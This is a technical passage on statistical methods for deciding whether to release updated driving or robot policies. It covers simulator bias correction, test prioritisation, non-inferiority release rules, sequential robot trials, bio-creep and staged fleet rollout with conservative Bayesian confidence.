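SPIBB, a method published by Romain Laroche and colleagues in 2019, lets the new policy depart from the old one only where there is enough recorded data. The developer sets a minimum number of observations, and if the data contain fewer examples of an action in a given situation, the new policy must choose that action there as often as the old one did. With high probability, the new policy is then at most slightly worse than the old one, and the amount by which it could be worse shrinks as the minimum rises.

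This principle is attractive for school buses and other rare encounters, but hard to apply to a driving network. The original guarantee assumes a limited list of situations that the developer can count. Two camera images are practically never identical, so the developer has to group them, and the groups may hide important differences. It is also hard to keep the network's behaviour fixed in rare situations while retraining it on common ones, because the same weights determine its behaviour in both.

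Both guarantees also concern the average score. If failures determined that score, the candidate in the invented school-bus table could satisfy either guarantee even though it fails much more often at buses.

### Correcting the simulator with real trials

A few real trials can correct a simulator's bias if the developer repeats each one in simulation. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated attempts. In 60 attempts carried out both ways, it succeeds 88% of the time in simulation and 80% in reality. The corrected estimate is

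90% + (80% − 88%) = 82%.

This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, in which a small set of reliable measurements corrects a large set of easily obtained predictions. A closely related method, control variates, multiplies the simulated results by a factor chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

The value of the extra simulations depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. With control variates and unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its value with real trials alone. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, while 0.3 removes only 9%.

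Luo and colleagues, who work mainly at Nvidia, tested this on real driving. They reconstructed 138 recorded intersection drives in a simulator, added 781 simulated drives, and estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle. The correlation was 0.995, and the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives. But the same driving policy produced both the recordings and the paired data, and a reconstruction should match a recording closely when the policy repeats what it did before. Simulating a candidate that leaves the recorded path relies much more on the simulator's own predictions, so the correlation could be lower. The developer would need real drives by the candidate to measure it.

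A weak simulator contributed little in Luo and colleagues' test with a four-legged robot. The correlation between simulated and real results for how accurately the robot followed speed commands was 0.07, and 400 simulated runs reduced the variance of the estimate by less than 1%. A learned correction raised the correlation to 0.62. Luo and colleagues calculate that 145 paired trials would then give the same precision as 200, but this excludes the 50 trials used to fit the correction. Counting those, the saving is about five trials.

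Simulation reduced real-world testing less in robot-arm experiments than in the driving test. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, scored a policy from 0 to 1 on picking up and placing 60 real objects, and simulated the same objects and 700 others. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and adding the simulations narrowed the 90% interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. Real trials alone would have needed over 25% more effort to produce an interval that narrow. For a second policy, π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was a little over 20%.

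When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest of π0's four starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. The policy, robot and simulator had not changed, so a simulator that is useful under some conditions may be useless under slightly different ones. Running more simulations would not have helped, because the differences between the paired trials limit the precision. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of correction for tests of delicate robot tasks.

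These methods estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues leave measures of rare, extreme outcomes to future work. Suppose a developer has 138 paired drives and none of them includes a crash, real or simulated. The measured bias is then zero, so the corrected crash rate equals the simulator's. But by the 3/n rule, the simulator could still be missing real crashes in as many as 2% of drives. To correct a crash rate of one in 100,000 drives, the developer would need to do enough real driving to see crashes, which the simulator was meant to help avoid.

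### Choosing which tests to repeat

A developer with a large library of simulated tests may not have time to run them all after every update. Researchers from several universities and General Motors proposed a method called CRISP, which uses the old version's results to decide what to run first. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) tested it on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, with seven simulated vehicles and 22 driving scenarios. The 224 tests took 59 hours in total.

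Each test has a safety margin, such as how far the car stayed above the minimum distance to the vehicle in front. CRISP starts with the tests that the old software passed by the smallest margins. If all seven vehicles had similar margins in a scenario, CRISP can save more time by testing only the one with the smallest margin and assuming that the others would give the same result. The old software passed every test, so every failure after an update was a regression.

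| Update | Tests that failed | Tests run to find the first failure, using CRISP | Tests run to find the first failure, in random order | Failures missed when CRISP skipped the most tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking limited to 10% | 46 of 133 | 3 | 3.2 | 15% |
| Shorter following distance and weaker braking | 23 of 133 | 9 | 2.8 | 4% |
| Steering limited to 10% | 33 of 91 | 1 | 4.8 | 18% |
| Controller plans fewer steps ahead | 25 of 91 | 1 | 2.6 | 68% |
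| Road-curvature signal cut to a tenth | 7 of 91 | 1 | 13.2 | 0% |

CRISP usually found a failure quickly, but random order did better for the second update, which changed the car's behaviour more fundamentally. An older method that looks for sudden jumps in the car's signals found the first failure in 1.6 tests on average, compared with 3.0 for CRISP. CRISP found the full set of failures slightly earlier on average.

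Skipping the most tests saved 26% to 30% of the running time. That is much less than the expected saving of about 86% if, as Bombarda and colleagues say, this setting runs each scenario with only one of the seven vehicles and the tests take about equally long. In the worst case, it missed 17 of 25 failures. A developer who blocks an update after any failure would still have blocked this one, but might have fixed only the eight failures that the tests found.

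These updates were easy to catch, since between 8% and 36% of the relevant tests failed. The controllers were conventional and planned with a mathematical model, so the results do not show how CRISP would perform on a retrained network. CRISP mainly assumes that updates cause failures where the old version was already close to failing. But a retrained policy can also fail where the old one had a wide margin, and CRISP would run those tests last or skip them. It is therefore reasonable to use the old version's margins to order tests, but risky to skip tests because those margins were wide.

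Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026, *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*) select tests from a very large study of ordinary driving to represent normal conditions and cover high-risk cases. A selection based on traffic data doesn't become outdated whenever the policy changes, but it also doesn't focus on what the update changed.

### Do simulated failure rates match real ones?

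The experiments described here provide little evidence that simulated failure rates match real ones. O'Kelly and colleagues compared their sampler with more runs of the same simulator, so they tested the sampling but not the simulator's accuracy. Warner and colleagues did not estimate a failure rate. Luo, Badithela and their colleagues did compare simulation with reality in paired trials, but they compared average distances, tracking errors and task scores rather than failure rates.

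*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without showing that their results reflect real outcomes. It also found that only four scenarios in one set of 52 were distinct, since the others varied only in objects that did not affect the driving. Counting such scenarios separately exaggerates both the number of failures and the variety of the test. Tests that pushed the surrounding traffic to extremes, without regard to what the tested car could physically do, also gave highly inaccurate results.

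Evidence that a simulator ranks policies correctly is more common. Badithela and colleagues cite several robot studies in which simulated and real rankings agreed well. A simulator that misses the same share of both versions' failures also gives the correct ratio between their failure rates. Suppose the current version fails 10 times per million miles and the candidate fails 20 times. A simulator that reproduces half of each version's failures would give 5 and 10, which preserves the doubling. But if it reproduces half of the current version's failures and only a tenth of the candidate's, it gives 5 and 2, so a doubling looks like a 60% reduction. This is a particular risk if engineers have spent years adjusting the simulator to reproduce the current version's failures.

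A developer could test a simulator on earlier updates by using it to predict how each one changed the rate of hard braking, for example, and comparing the predictions with the fleet's records. Hard braking is common enough for a large fleet to measure its rate for each version. Crashes are too rare for that, so the developer would still have to argue that a simulator that predicts changes in hard braking also predicts changes in crash rates.

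A harder test of a simulator is whether it can detect known regressions. Waymo, for instance, could run its August 2025 release and the one before it through the same simulated school-bus encounters. If the simulator showed no deterioration between them, a similar result for the next candidate would be little evidence that it was no less safe. Detecting the regression would be more convincing if the simulator dated from before August 2025, because engineers who already know about a fault can add the situation that reveals it.

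## What rule should decide whether a candidate is released?

Zhang and colleagues compare three rules for deciding whether to release a tested candidate or keep the current version. Let D̂ be the candidate's average test score minus the current version's, where higher scores are better. In a pass/fail test, D̂ is the difference between the two pass rates. Let σ be the standard error of D̂, ε the margin, and z the multiplier for the chosen confidence level (1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound).

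- The point-estimate rule releases the candidate if D̂ ≥ −ε.
- The harm-detection rule releases it if D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε, so it blocks only candidates that the test shows to be unacceptable.
- The non-inferiority rule releases it if D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε, so it passes only candidates that the test shows to be acceptable.

Suppose a candidate's true loss exactly equals the margin and the estimate has a normal distribution. The point-estimate rule releases this candidate 50% of the time, the harm-detection rule 95% of the time and the non-inferiority rule 5% of the time. These probabilities do not depend on the size of the test. More data only help the rules distinguish candidates whose true loss is below the margin from those whose true loss is above it.

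### How often each rule releases a harmful candidate

Zhang and colleagues simulated the rules with a margin of 0.02. Each comparison between the two versions gave a score difference of +0.2 or −0.2, and each scenario group had 512 comparisons. The harmful candidate lost 0.022 on average in one group, just beyond the margin, and gained 0.08 in every other group. The safe candidate gained 0.01 in every group. The table shows how often the rules released each candidate in 20,000 trials. The non-inferiority test used exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation.

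| Number of groups | Harmful candidate, point-estimate rule | Harmful candidate, harm-detection rule | Harmful candidate, non-inferiority rule | Safe candidate, non-inferiority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 92.7% | 2.9% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 40.6% | 98.9% | 2.6% | 69.4% |
| 32 | 40.9% | 99.7% | 2.6% | 23.9% |

With 32 groups, the harm-detection rule released the harmful candidate in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for the non-inferiority rule. The harm-detection rule does worse with more groups because of a common precaution against false alarms. Testing each of 32 groups at the 5% level would often flag a group by chance, so the developer divides the 5% by 32. Blocking the release then takes much stronger evidence of harm in a group.

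The harmful candidate was only 0.002 beyond the limit, so these figures overstate how easily a much worse candidate would pass. By the same binomial calculation, with 32 groups and a loss of 0.05, two and a half times the margin, the harm-detection rule would release the candidate about 34% of the time, while the non-inferiority rule would practically never release it.

### Requiring every group to pass

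Statisticians usually make their tests stricter when they run many at once, because each test is another chance of a false positive. A rule that requires non-inferiority in every group doesn't need this correction. Suppose a candidate is unacceptable at junctions. It has to pass the junction test to be released, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so. Requiring it to pass other tests as well can't raise its chance of release, so the limit stays at 5% however many groups there are. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

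Adding the unnecessary correction would be costly. With eight groups, it cut the safe candidate's chance of release from 69% to 16%.

Even without the correction, a good candidate is less likely to pass as the number of groups grows, because one unlucky result is enough to block it. The safe candidate was better than the current version in all 32 groups, but with 512 comparisons per group it passed only 24% of the time. With 2,048, it passed in practically every trial. A good candidate also passes more often if results in different groups tend to rise and fall together. When half the comparisons shared the same random variation across all 32 groups, the safe candidate passed 63% of the time, and when all of them did, 96%.

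Merging groups can hide a regression in one of them, so it is better to keep them separate and run more tests in those where the candidate seems closest to the limit. The developer can use development data to identify these groups before the final test begins.

### Testing both versions on the same scenarios

A comparison is more precise if both versions face the same scenarios. Some scenarios are hard for any policy, and in a paired test this difficulty affects both scores and largely cancels out. The variance of the difference is

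variance of candidate's score + variance of current version's score − 2 × covariance.

The covariance is high when the two versions tend to pass and fail the same scenarios. In the first ContinualDrive run, for example, Diffusion Planner with replay and its starting version had different outcomes on only three of 56 scenarios. At their pass rates, testing each version on a separate set of scenarios would take sets more than four times as large to match the precision of a paired test.

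Pairing is easy in simulation, if the simulator is valid for both versions, and often possible on a test track. It is impossible in ordinary traffic because two cars cannot meet the same pedestrian at the same moment under the same conditions.

The pairs also have to be independent. Suppose a developer cuts ten scenarios from each recorded drive, and the score differences within a drive have a correlation of 0.3. A thousand pairs then provide only as much information as 270 independent ones. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for comparing two models on clustered data like these. An analyst who ignores the clusters will underestimate σ and release too many harmful candidates.

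### How many pairs the developer needs

Zhang and colleagues give a formula for a number of pairs that is always sufficient. For each group, it is

n = W²/(2γ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))².

W is the width of the range of possible score differences. In a pass/fail test, the difference ranges from −1 to +1, so W is 2. γ is the gap between the candidate's true performance and the limit, and K is the number of groups. α is the permitted chance of releasing an unacceptable candidate, and β is the permitted chance of blocking a good one.

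Suppose there are eight groups, the gap is 0.05, α is 5% and the developer wants 80% power, so β is 20%. The first part of the formula is 4/(2 × 0.05²) = 800, and the second is (1.73 + 1.92)², or about 13.3. The developer therefore needs about 10,700 pairs in each group, or 85,000 in total.

This number is large because the formula assumes worst-case variation in the scores and ignores the precision gained from pairing. If the two versions disagree on only 4% of scenarios, a normal approximation gives about 210 pairs per group. That approximation is unreliable with only about eight disagreements, but it suggests an exact paired test would need far fewer than 10,700 pairs.

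The difference is even larger for rare failures. Suppose both versions fail 50 times per 100,000 school-bus encounters and the margin is 10 per 100,000. The formula gives about 2.7 billion pairs per group, while the normal approximation gives about 1.3 million, even if the two versions never fail in the same encounter. A developer with a good simulator might run a million pairs, but nobody could collect that many on a test track.

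Zhang and colleagues also tried the non-inferiority rule on real data, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated each of the ten digits as a group, with 35 to 37 test images and a margin of three percentage points. In five runs, they continued training on only half the digits, which reduced overall accuracy from 94.8% to 73.0%. Blending the old and new weights then produced candidates about as accurate as the current version. In five further runs, they continued training on all the digits, and the blended candidates averaged 95.4% to 95.7% accuracy. The rule kept the current version in all ten runs.

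The test was almost certain to withhold the candidate. With 36 images per digit, it required the candidate to be about 38 percentage points more accurate than the current version, which was impossible because that version was usually over 90% accurate. A more sensitive test would not have solved the problem, because even if a candidate made no new errors on 36 images, the developer could rule out only a new-error rate above about 8%. Ruling out a rate above 3% takes about 100 images per digit with no new errors. The experiment shows that the procedure can withhold a candidate as intended, but the paper has no example of it approving a useful update on real data.

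### Trying many candidates on one test set

Developers rarely train just one candidate. They may save a network at many points during training or try several mixtures of data. If they test all of these on the same data and release any that passes, the 5% limit on false releases no longer holds. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly less safe than the rule allows. Each had a little under a 4% chance of passing, but at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% limit by 100 for each test reduced the chance of a false release to 3.0%.

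The simulation treated the candidates' results as independent. Networks saved during the same training run resemble each other and tend to pass or fail together, so the chance of a false release would usually rise more slowly with the number of candidates. The correction is valid whether or not the results are independent. In the example with eight groups, correcting for 100 candidates increases the number of pairs per group only from about 10,700 to 17,500.

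The developer can avoid correcting for multiple tests by choosing one candidate on separate development data and running the final test only on that candidate. Another valid method is to fix the order of the candidates in advance, test each at the full 5% level and stop at the first failure. If a weak candidate comes early in the order, testing can stop before it reaches a good one.

### Repairing a candidate and testing it again

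A candidate that is retrained after failing a test needs new test data, or a plan for repeated testing that the developer fixed before seeing the first result. If the developer studies the failures, retrains the candidate and runs the same test again, the candidate has learned from the test data, directly or through the developer's choices. It may pass because it handles those particular scenarios well, without being any better at similar ones. Under Zhang and colleagues' procedure, a failure ends the attempt and the current version stays in service.

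A developer can overfit to the test data even if the only feedback is whether each modification was approved. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who tested 50 modifications on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible one, so every modification made it worse. After each approval, the developer pushed the model further in the same direction. With an uncorrected test at the 10% level, the developer got at least one worse model approved 75% of the time. By the end, the test indicated that accuracy had improved by at least 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but accuracy on new data had fallen by 0.025 on average.

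A simple correction must cover every modification the developer might have proposed after any sequence of answers. Fifteen rounds of testing allow 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible modifications, and dividing the error limit among all of them makes approval very difficult. Feng and colleagues instead pass an approved modification's share of the error limit on to later tests, and also account for the similarity between successive models. In a second simulation, with 800 test cases and mostly beneficial updates, the simple correction approved two updates on average and their best method approved 5.5. That method requires the developer to describe a planned series of updates in advance, and works best if the actual updates stay close to the plan.

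An operator of driverless cars can often collect new test data for common situations between releases. New data on rare encounters is harder to collect, so developers are more tempted to reuse the old data. Old failures are still worth keeping as regression tests, but they can't replace new data.

### Comparing policies on physical robots

Tests on physical robots are slow because someone has to reset the objects after every attempt. Researchers often run only 10 to 60 trials per policy and would like to stop early if the result is clear. But repeating an ordinary significance test as results come in raises the chance of a false positive. If two policies are equally good, running a two-sided 5% test after each of five equal batches will wrongly show a difference about 14% of the time.

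Sequential tests allow for these repeated looks at the data. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP for trials that either succeed or fail. The tester first sets the error limit and the maximum number of trials. STEP spreads the error limit evenly over the possible stopping points. For each point, it calculates which combinations of successes would be too unlikely if the new policy were no better, and the tester stops if the results match one of them. In most of the paper's comparisons, STEP stopped almost as early as an ideal test that was given both policies' success rates beforehand.

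The table shows some of the results. The first three comparisons used physical robots and a 5% error limit, and the others used simulation and a 1% limit.

| Task | Success rates compared | Maximum trials per policy | Trials per policy before STEP decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Clean up a spill | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Put a carrot on a plate | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
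| Put a spoon on a towel | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 |
| Put an aubergine in a basket | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stack cubes | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The towel test is the closest to a software update, because it compared two versions from the same training run. The spill test compared one policy's performance on familiar and unfamiliar objects. In the carrot test, the difference of eight percentage points was too small for STEP to reach a decision. Snyder and colleagues estimate that confirming a difference of that size would require allowing up to about 500 trials per policy.

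A robot that completes most of a task before failing provides more information than the word "failure" conveys. *Beyond Binary Success* therefore extends sequential testing to scores between 0 and 1. The method starts with an evidence score of 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies that score by

1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score),

where ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the method sets using earlier trials only. If ξ is 0.5 and the new policy scores 0.8 to the old one's 0.5, the evidence grows by 15%. The tester concludes that the new policy is better when the evidence reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, the evidence has no tendency to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%.

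In tests of five tasks on physical robots, a fixed plan would have required 500 trials in total, STEP 376, and the method with partial credit 286. In simulation, the totals were 2,000, 1,280 and 598. However, partial credit can hide a safety problem, because a policy that usually gets further through a task might also drop heavy objects more often. The tester therefore needs to count dangerous failures separately.

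These methods test whether a new policy is better, so a test of an update that is just as good will usually end without a decision. The partial-credit method can test non-inferiority instead if the tester adds the margin to the score difference inside the formula. The evidence then tends to grow unless the new policy is worse by at least the margin. But narrow margins require many trials. If both policies succeed 70% of the time, a test with a fixed number of trials needs about 1,040 trials of each policy to rule out a drop of five percentage points with 80% power, and about 260 of each to rule out a drop of ten points.

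Ranking several candidates takes many comparisons. Ten policies require 45, and dividing the error limit equally among them wastes many trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead transfers settled comparisons' shares of the limit to the remaining ones and chooses which policy to test next as results arrive. The tester can use simulated results to set the initial shares. A poor simulator slows the test but does not weaken its guarantee, as long as the tester fixes those shares before the physical trials begin. The method needed up to 50% fewer physical trials than earlier methods with similar guarantees.

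### Who should set the margin?

A developer has a financial interest in a wide margin because more updates will pass. Other road users would suffer much of the additional harm and have no say in the release, so leaving the margin entirely to the developer is hard to justify. But the developer usually knows best which failures are dangerous and what the update is meant to improve. It is reasonable for the developer to propose the margins and for someone independent to approve them before the test.

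The proposal should state how much harm each margin permits. If a fleet meets a million stopped school buses a year, a margin of 10 failures per 100,000 encounters permits up to 100 additional failures a year. The approver can judge that number more easily than a statistical tolerance of 0.0001. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend setting margins by what they mean in the application, and warn against basing them on the uncertainty in the results of a candidate the developer hopes to release.

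Setting a separate margin for each group can also permit an overall decline, since a candidate might be slightly worse in every group. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, address this by requiring an update to be non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. They note that manufacturers have sometimes changed medical products mainly to extend patents or to make comparison harder for competitors. Requiring an improvement makes such changes harder to approve, but it would also block an update that only made the software cheaper to run.

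### Small losses over many updates

Drug researchers call the build-up of small permitted losses over successive approvals "bio-creep". Feng and colleagues simulated it for diagnostic software, with a margin of five percentage points. The table shows sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software correctly identifies. For the first two simulations, the table gives the final version's sensitivity, and for the third it gives the average over the whole period.

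| Approval rule | Updates gradually get worse, final sensitivity | Updates alternately improve and get worse, final sensitivity | Updates train on more and more data, average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve every update | Not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
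| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

When the updates gradually got worse, comparing each one with the last approved version allowed sensitivity to fall by about seven points. Comparing with the first version prevented most of this decline. But when the updates alternately improved and got worse, that rule allowed the software to lose much of its gains, because a worse update could still be better than the first version. Comparing with every approved version worked well in both cases. The form of this rule in the table also limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 consecutive rounds.

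A developer of driverless cars can apply the same rule in simulation by keeping the old software and running it on new scenarios. A simpler alternative is to set a total permitted loss for each group and subtract from it whenever an update uses part of its margin. The developer can also set a total error limit for a series of releases, because the chance of at least one error across several tests at the 5% level is well above 5%.

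These limits depend on stable conditions. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the usual methods for repeated testing control errors only if all the data come from the same distribution. When Feng and colleagues simulated conditions in which the better of two versions kept changing, their rule approved harmful updates. Final sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% if the software had never changed. A fleet that expands into new cities could have a similar problem, and its operator would need to repeat earlier comparisons there.

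### The cost of keeping the current version

Withholding an update also causes harm if the update is a real improvement. In the simulation with growing training data, software updated under the strictest rule missed about 17% of patients with the disease, averaged over the whole period. It would have missed about 8% if every update had been approved, and 43% if it had never been updated. Most of the additional missed cases under strict testing came from delay, because the software eventually reached almost the same accuracy under every rule that allowed updates.

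Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars covers four million miles a week and has 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's rate up to March 2026. If an update would prevent a fifth of these crashes, delaying it by 13 weeks would lead to about seven additional injury crashes. The non-inferiority rule does not account for this harm, because it limits only the chance of releasing a harmful update.

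Another rule is to choose whichever version has the lower expected number of crashes. Suppose the evidence gives an 80% chance that the candidate has 20% fewer crashes and a 20% chance that it has 20% more. Releasing it would reduce expected crashes by 12%, although a non-inferiority test with a 10% margin would probably block it. But the result depends heavily on how bad the unfavourable case could be. If crashes tripled in that case, releasing the candidate would instead increase expected crashes by 24%. An update can at most eliminate the current version's crashes, but it could multiply them many times. The developer also has to estimate the probabilities, often from limited data and with a financial interest in the answer.

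This asymmetry is a good reason to require non-inferiority for routine updates, particularly in groups where a failure could kill someone. The argument is weaker when the current version has a known serious fault. After Waymo discovered its school-bus fault, keeping the current version until a repair had passed testing in every group would have left cars driving past stopped buses. The operator can instead return to the last release before the fault, or keep its cars away from the situations that trigger it while the repair is tested. If neither is practical, the operator has to weigh the known harm against the chance that a hurried repair will cause more.

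## How can exposure be increased in steps?

In a staged release, the developer puts a candidate that has passed its tests on a few cars first, then increases its exposure in steps, taking each step only if the results of the last one are good enough. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the circular problem behind this practice. Only driving at scale can resolve the remaining uncertainty about a self-driving car, but that uncertainty is also a reason not to let it drive at scale. Small steps limit the harm a bad candidate can do before the developer finds out that it is bad. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) likewise suggests that operators restrict a system when evidence about it is limited, and relax the restrictions as confidence grows.

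### Running without control

The first step is to install the candidate but leave the current version driving. The candidate calculates what it would do from live sensor data, and the car records its choices without acting on them. Its mistakes endanger nobody, so the developer can run it on the whole fleet immediately. This exposes practical faults, such as a network that runs too slowly on the car's computer, and tests the candidate in current road conditions rather than on old recordings.

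Running the candidate without control is particularly good for checking its predictions. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a decision does not affect what happens next, later recordings can show whether it was right. If the candidate predicts that a pedestrian will wait at the kerb, the next few seconds show whether the pedestrian waited. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a change in predictions, so this stage could have recorded it, but somebody would still have had to find that record among many others. If two versions differ noticeably once every ten miles, a fleet that drives four million miles a week produces 400,000 disagreements a week.

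As in open-loop testing, the actions of a policy without control do not affect what happens next. Suppose the candidate steers slightly to the right, enough to shift the car by one centimetre every tenth of a second. The current version keeps the car centred, so each comparison starts from the middle of the lane and shows a difference of only one centimetre. If the candidate were driving and did not correct itself, the car would be a metre off course after ten seconds. Other drivers also react to the current version's movements rather than the candidate's. This stage therefore cannot measure the candidate's crash rate, however long it lasts.

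### Supervised driving

In the next stage, the candidate drives with a trained person ready to take over. Waymo (2026) says it is driving its new Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars this way to validate them for driverless operation. Errors can now build up on real roads, and other drivers react to the candidate. Late braking and awkward merging often become obvious.

The distances are short, however. A hundred test cars that each drive 200 miles a day cover 140,000 miles in a week. By the 3/n rule, a week without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 21 per million miles. In the most interesting events, the test driver takes over, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Supervised driving is also a poor test of how the service copes with an empty driver's seat, including how it handles mistakes by remote assistants like the one in Austin.

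### From a few driverless cars to the whole fleet

The developer can then put the candidate on a small part of the driverless fleet. This stage tests the complete service and can reveal fairly common failures, but it can easily miss rare ones. While Waymo's faulty release was in use, the fleet received about one school-bus citation per 1.2 million miles. If the release had run on 5% of a fleet driving two million miles a week, it would have led to about one citation every 12 weeks. Waymo's own recordings could have revealed the fault sooner, since not every violation leads to a citation. But Waymo used the release on a limited basis for almost four weeks before deploying it widely, and has reported no warning from that period.

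The choice of cars and places matters as much as their number. A trial on quiet streets in July will include hardly any encounters with school buses. A developer who knows what the update changed can first send cars where the change is most likely to matter, then use a representative sample of cars and places to estimate the overall failure rate.

A wider release can reveal rarer failures, as well as problems that only appear when many cars share the same software, such as several of them blocking one street. But a fault at this stage also affects many more people. Any fault that the small stage missed will cause harm later, so the small stage reduces total harm only if it is large enough, and someone watches it closely enough, to find the fault.

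### How much more driving does a clean record justify?

Slides by Strigini (2025) show why most of the uncertainty comes at the start of a release. Suppose that 90% of new airliner models have at most one accident per ten million flights, but 10% have one per hundred flights. The risk of an accident on a new model's first flight is then about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the bad models. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the model is almost certainly not a bad one, and the bad models' contribution to the risk on the next flight falls to about five in 100 million. But if the bad models have one accident per 1,000 flights, their contribution is still about four in 100,000, because a bad model has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 flights safely.

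In practice, nobody knows how bad the bad versions are. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable possibility, to estimate how likely a system is to complete a limited further period without a failure. Each failure-free period then justifies a longer one, a process the paper calls confidence bootstrapping.

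Suppose the developer is 90% confident that the candidate has no fault that could cause the failure in question. Let x be the probability that a faulty candidate would have completed all the driving so far without a failure. If the next stage is just as long, a faulty candidate would complete both with probability x². Given the clean record, the chance of completing the next stage is

(0.9 + 0.1x²)/(0.9 + 0.1x).

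The chance of completing the next stage is lowest when x is between the extremes. If x is close to 0, a fault would almost certainly have caused a failure by now, and if x is close to 1, the fault causes failures so rarely that the next stage will probably be clean too. Setting the derivative to zero gives x² + 18x − 9 = 0, so x is √90 − 9, or about 0.487. The chance of completing the next stage is then 2x, or about 97.4%. A mixture of several possible failure rates cannot give a lower figure.

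The clean record has reduced the probability of a fault from 10% to about 5%. If the fault is present, it has about an even chance of causing a failure in the next stage, so the risk of failure in that stage is 2.6%.

Bishop and colleagues do not print this figure, but it agrees with their results. According to their table, if the next stage is equally long, a prior confidence of 82% is needed to guarantee a 95% chance of success and 96% to guarantee a 99% chance, and 90% falls between the two. The same calculation for a next stage five times as long gives 94%, which they do print. The table below shows some of their results.

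| Length of next stage, compared with all driving so far | Prior confidence needed for a 90% chance of no failure | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as long | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equally long | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Five times as long | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as long | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Much of the confidence in a short stage comes from the driving so far, but confidence in a very long stage has to come almost entirely from what the developer believed beforehand.

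If a fleet drives four million miles a week and the candidate drives 1% of them in the first week, the candidate can reach the whole fleet in the ninth week when each weekly stage covers as many miles as it has already driven. If each stage can cover five times as many miles as it has already driven, it gets there in the fourth week, but the guaranteed chance of completing each stage falls from 97.4% to 94%. The total risk over eight stages at 2.6% each cannot exceed 10%, even though the separate risks add up to 21%, because a version without the fault never fails.

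The calculation offers little protection in the first week because there is no driving data yet. The only guarantee is the 90% prior, so the first stage should be small or supervised.

Confidence based on a fleet's past driving also lasts for less time if the fleet is growing. When an operator adds cars at a constant rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time, so a fleet that has grown steadily for ten weeks will drive the same distance again in just over four more weeks. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, a fourfold increase in production after five years shortens the period for which they have 95% confidence from 7.2 years to 4.5.

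### When some failures are inevitable

Bishop and colleagues think a failure rate of zero is plausible for simple vehicles in mines or factories, where a well-verified safety system might cover every hazard, but they do not expect it of cars on public roads. For cars, the developer can start from a belief that the failure rate is below some very small bound. The calculation is still approximately right as long as a version with a failure rate at that bound would probably not fail during the next stage.

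In one example, a developer is 80% confident that a car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accident in each stage. Each stage can cover up to three times the total distance driven so far. One test car drives 10,000 kilometres in the first month, three cars drive in the second and nine in the third. After 13 car-months without an accident, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months. The three-times rule is an approximation that holds for about the first million kilometres, over which even a car that averages one accident per 100 million kilometres would have only a 1% chance of an accident. A fleet driving four million miles a week covers that distance in about a day.

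Beyond that point, the developer can use a more exact calculation, but the predicted failure rate never falls below the initial bound, however long the system runs without failure. Bishop and colleagues suggest lowering the bound with other evidence, such as further simulation, but leave open how far this would work.

### What a new update does to the accumulated confidence

The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, so after an update the count of miles driven restarts at zero unless the developer can show that the change did not reduce safety. *Certified Control* (2021) goes further and says that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles.

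Suppose the current version has a guaranteed 97.4% chance of completing the next stage, and the developer replaces it with a retrained policy. If the developer ignores the old record and has the same 90% prior confidence in the new policy, the guarantee falls back to 90%. If the developer can instead justify a 95% belief that the update is no worse, whatever the old record shows, the risk is at most 5% from the update plus 2.6% from any inherited fault, so the guarantee is 92.4%. With a 99% belief, it is 96.4%.

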